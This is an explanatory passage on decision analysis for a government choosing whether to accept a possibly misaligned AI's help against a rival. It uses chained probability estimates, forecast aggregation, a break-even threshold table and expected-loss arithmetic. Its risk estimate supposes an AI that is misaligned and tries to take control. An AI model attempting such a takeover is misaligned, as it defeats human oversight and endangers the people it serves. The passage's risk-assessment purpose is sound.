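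A structured estimate breaks a hard question into easier ones. Suppose an analyst estimates a 30% chance that a system is misaligned, a 40% chance that it would then try to take control, and a 50% chance that it would succeed if it tried. Multiplying these gives 6%, so the group should refuse. A colleague whose figures are each a third lower (20%, 27% and 33%) gets 1.8%, so the group should accept. The analysts still disagree, but they can see which step to investigate. Their totals can be too low if they leave out other ways a catastrophe could happen.

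How a government combines forecasts can also decide the result. If half its advisers say 0.1% and half say 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, which favours refusal. The geometric mean, here the square root of the two forecasts multiplied together, is 1%, which favours acceptance. If each group is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is correct for calculating expected loss. A government should choose its method before it sees the forecasts, so that nobody can pick a method to get the result they want.

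### Starting from the break-even probability

Officials can avoid some of these difficulties by working out the break-even probability before they discuss the AI. They agree how bad defeat and an AI catastrophe would be, then estimate the rival's chance of victory if they refuse the AI's help. In the base case, the break-even probability is 2%. They consider the evidence about the AI only after this, to judge whether the probability of a catastrophe is above or below 2%.

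This is easier than asking for an exact probability, and it gives officials something to compare the AI danger with. Hsee and colleagues proposed that people who know only the neutral point on a scale will mostly sort values into good and bad. That is a crude way to judge a programmer, but it is almost enough for deciding whether to accept or refuse.

The break-even probability moves with the rival's chance of victory:

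| Rival's chance of victory | Break-even probability | AI danger of 0.5% | AI danger of 1.5% | AI danger of 3% | AI danger of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 20% | 2% | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| 40% | 4% | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

If the evidence puts the AI danger near 0.5% or 5%, officials can disagree about the rival's chances anywhere in this range and still make the same choice. At 1.5% or 3%, they need a better estimate of those chances. If refusing would leave some AI danger in place, they should compare the break-even probability with the danger that accepting would add.

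Vivid memories of war could still bias the first step of the procedure by leading officials to set the break-even probability too high. Separate teams could estimate the two dangers without knowing each other's figures. That would make it harder for people who favour the AI to raise the estimate for the rival once they learn how risky the AI is.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't clearly show which side of the threshold the AI danger is on. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%. Accepting has an expected loss of 27.5, so refusing, at 20, is better. If a test could reveal which figure was right, the group could accept at 0.5%, for an expected loss of 5, and refuse at 5%, for a loss of 20. The average would be 12.5, so the test would reduce the expected loss by 7.5. But if waiting for the result raised the rival's chance of victory by eight percentage points whatever the group then decided,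 the delay would add 8 to the expected loss, and the group should refuse without waiting.
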